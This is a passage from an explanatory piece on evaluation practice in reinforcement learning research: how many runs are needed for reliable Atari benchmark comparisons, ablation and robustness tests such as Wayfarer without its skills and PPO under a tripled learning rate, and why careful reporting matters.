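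Jordan and colleagues' figure of 100 runs is much more pessimistic than the result from Agarwal and colleagues, who found that intervals from ten runs per game worked well on Atari 100k. But Jordan and colleagues used the ordinary mean, had fewer tasks, and required the intervals for all eight methods to be correct at the same time. Their own results suggest that adding tasks reduces the uncertainty. Their figure therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a comparison of two agents on 26 or more games.

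The second objection is harder to answer with more computation. In a survey of reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, Jordan and colleagues found that 91% of those with experiments measured performance, but only about 35% included what they call scientific testing, meaning a controlled experiment to find out how a method works.

Wayfarer scores higher than Rainbow in its paper's comparison, but the two agents differ in many ways. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained a version of Wayfarer without the learned skills, three times per game for 100 million frames. The full agent's interquartile mean was 1.44 times as high, so the skills appear to be an important part of its success. Zhang and colleagues instead tested what happens when the learning rate is roughly tripled. Their method lost 0.9% of its score and PPO lost 54.5%, a difference that a ranking at the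 best settings would not show.

Scientific tests can also require fewer runs because researchers can design them to produce a large effect. A handful of runs is enough to detect a drop as big as PPO's in lazy-enemy Pong, whereas detecting a 10% improvement across the whole Atari suite might take dozens.

Castro agrees that researchers should pay more attention to why agents succeed, but he sees this as a reason to keep using Atari. He accepts that the benchmark might have outlived its usefulness if the only goal were to play Atari games well. He still considers it a good place to test explanations of agents' success, because reviewers know the games and their quirks, and independent designers made them. He suggests checking whether the gains in each game fit earlier results and hold when the settings change.

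Rankings are still useful for some purposes. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job needs to know which one performs best and may not care why. Jordan and colleagues want researchers to stop treating a higher score as sufficient proof that an idea is right, but they don't want to abolish benchmarks.

Scientific tests also need careful reporting, because most of them still compare scores. If Wayfarer's developers had used a different frame skip to train the version without skills, or had reported only that version's worst run, the experiment would not have shown how the skills affected the agent's score.
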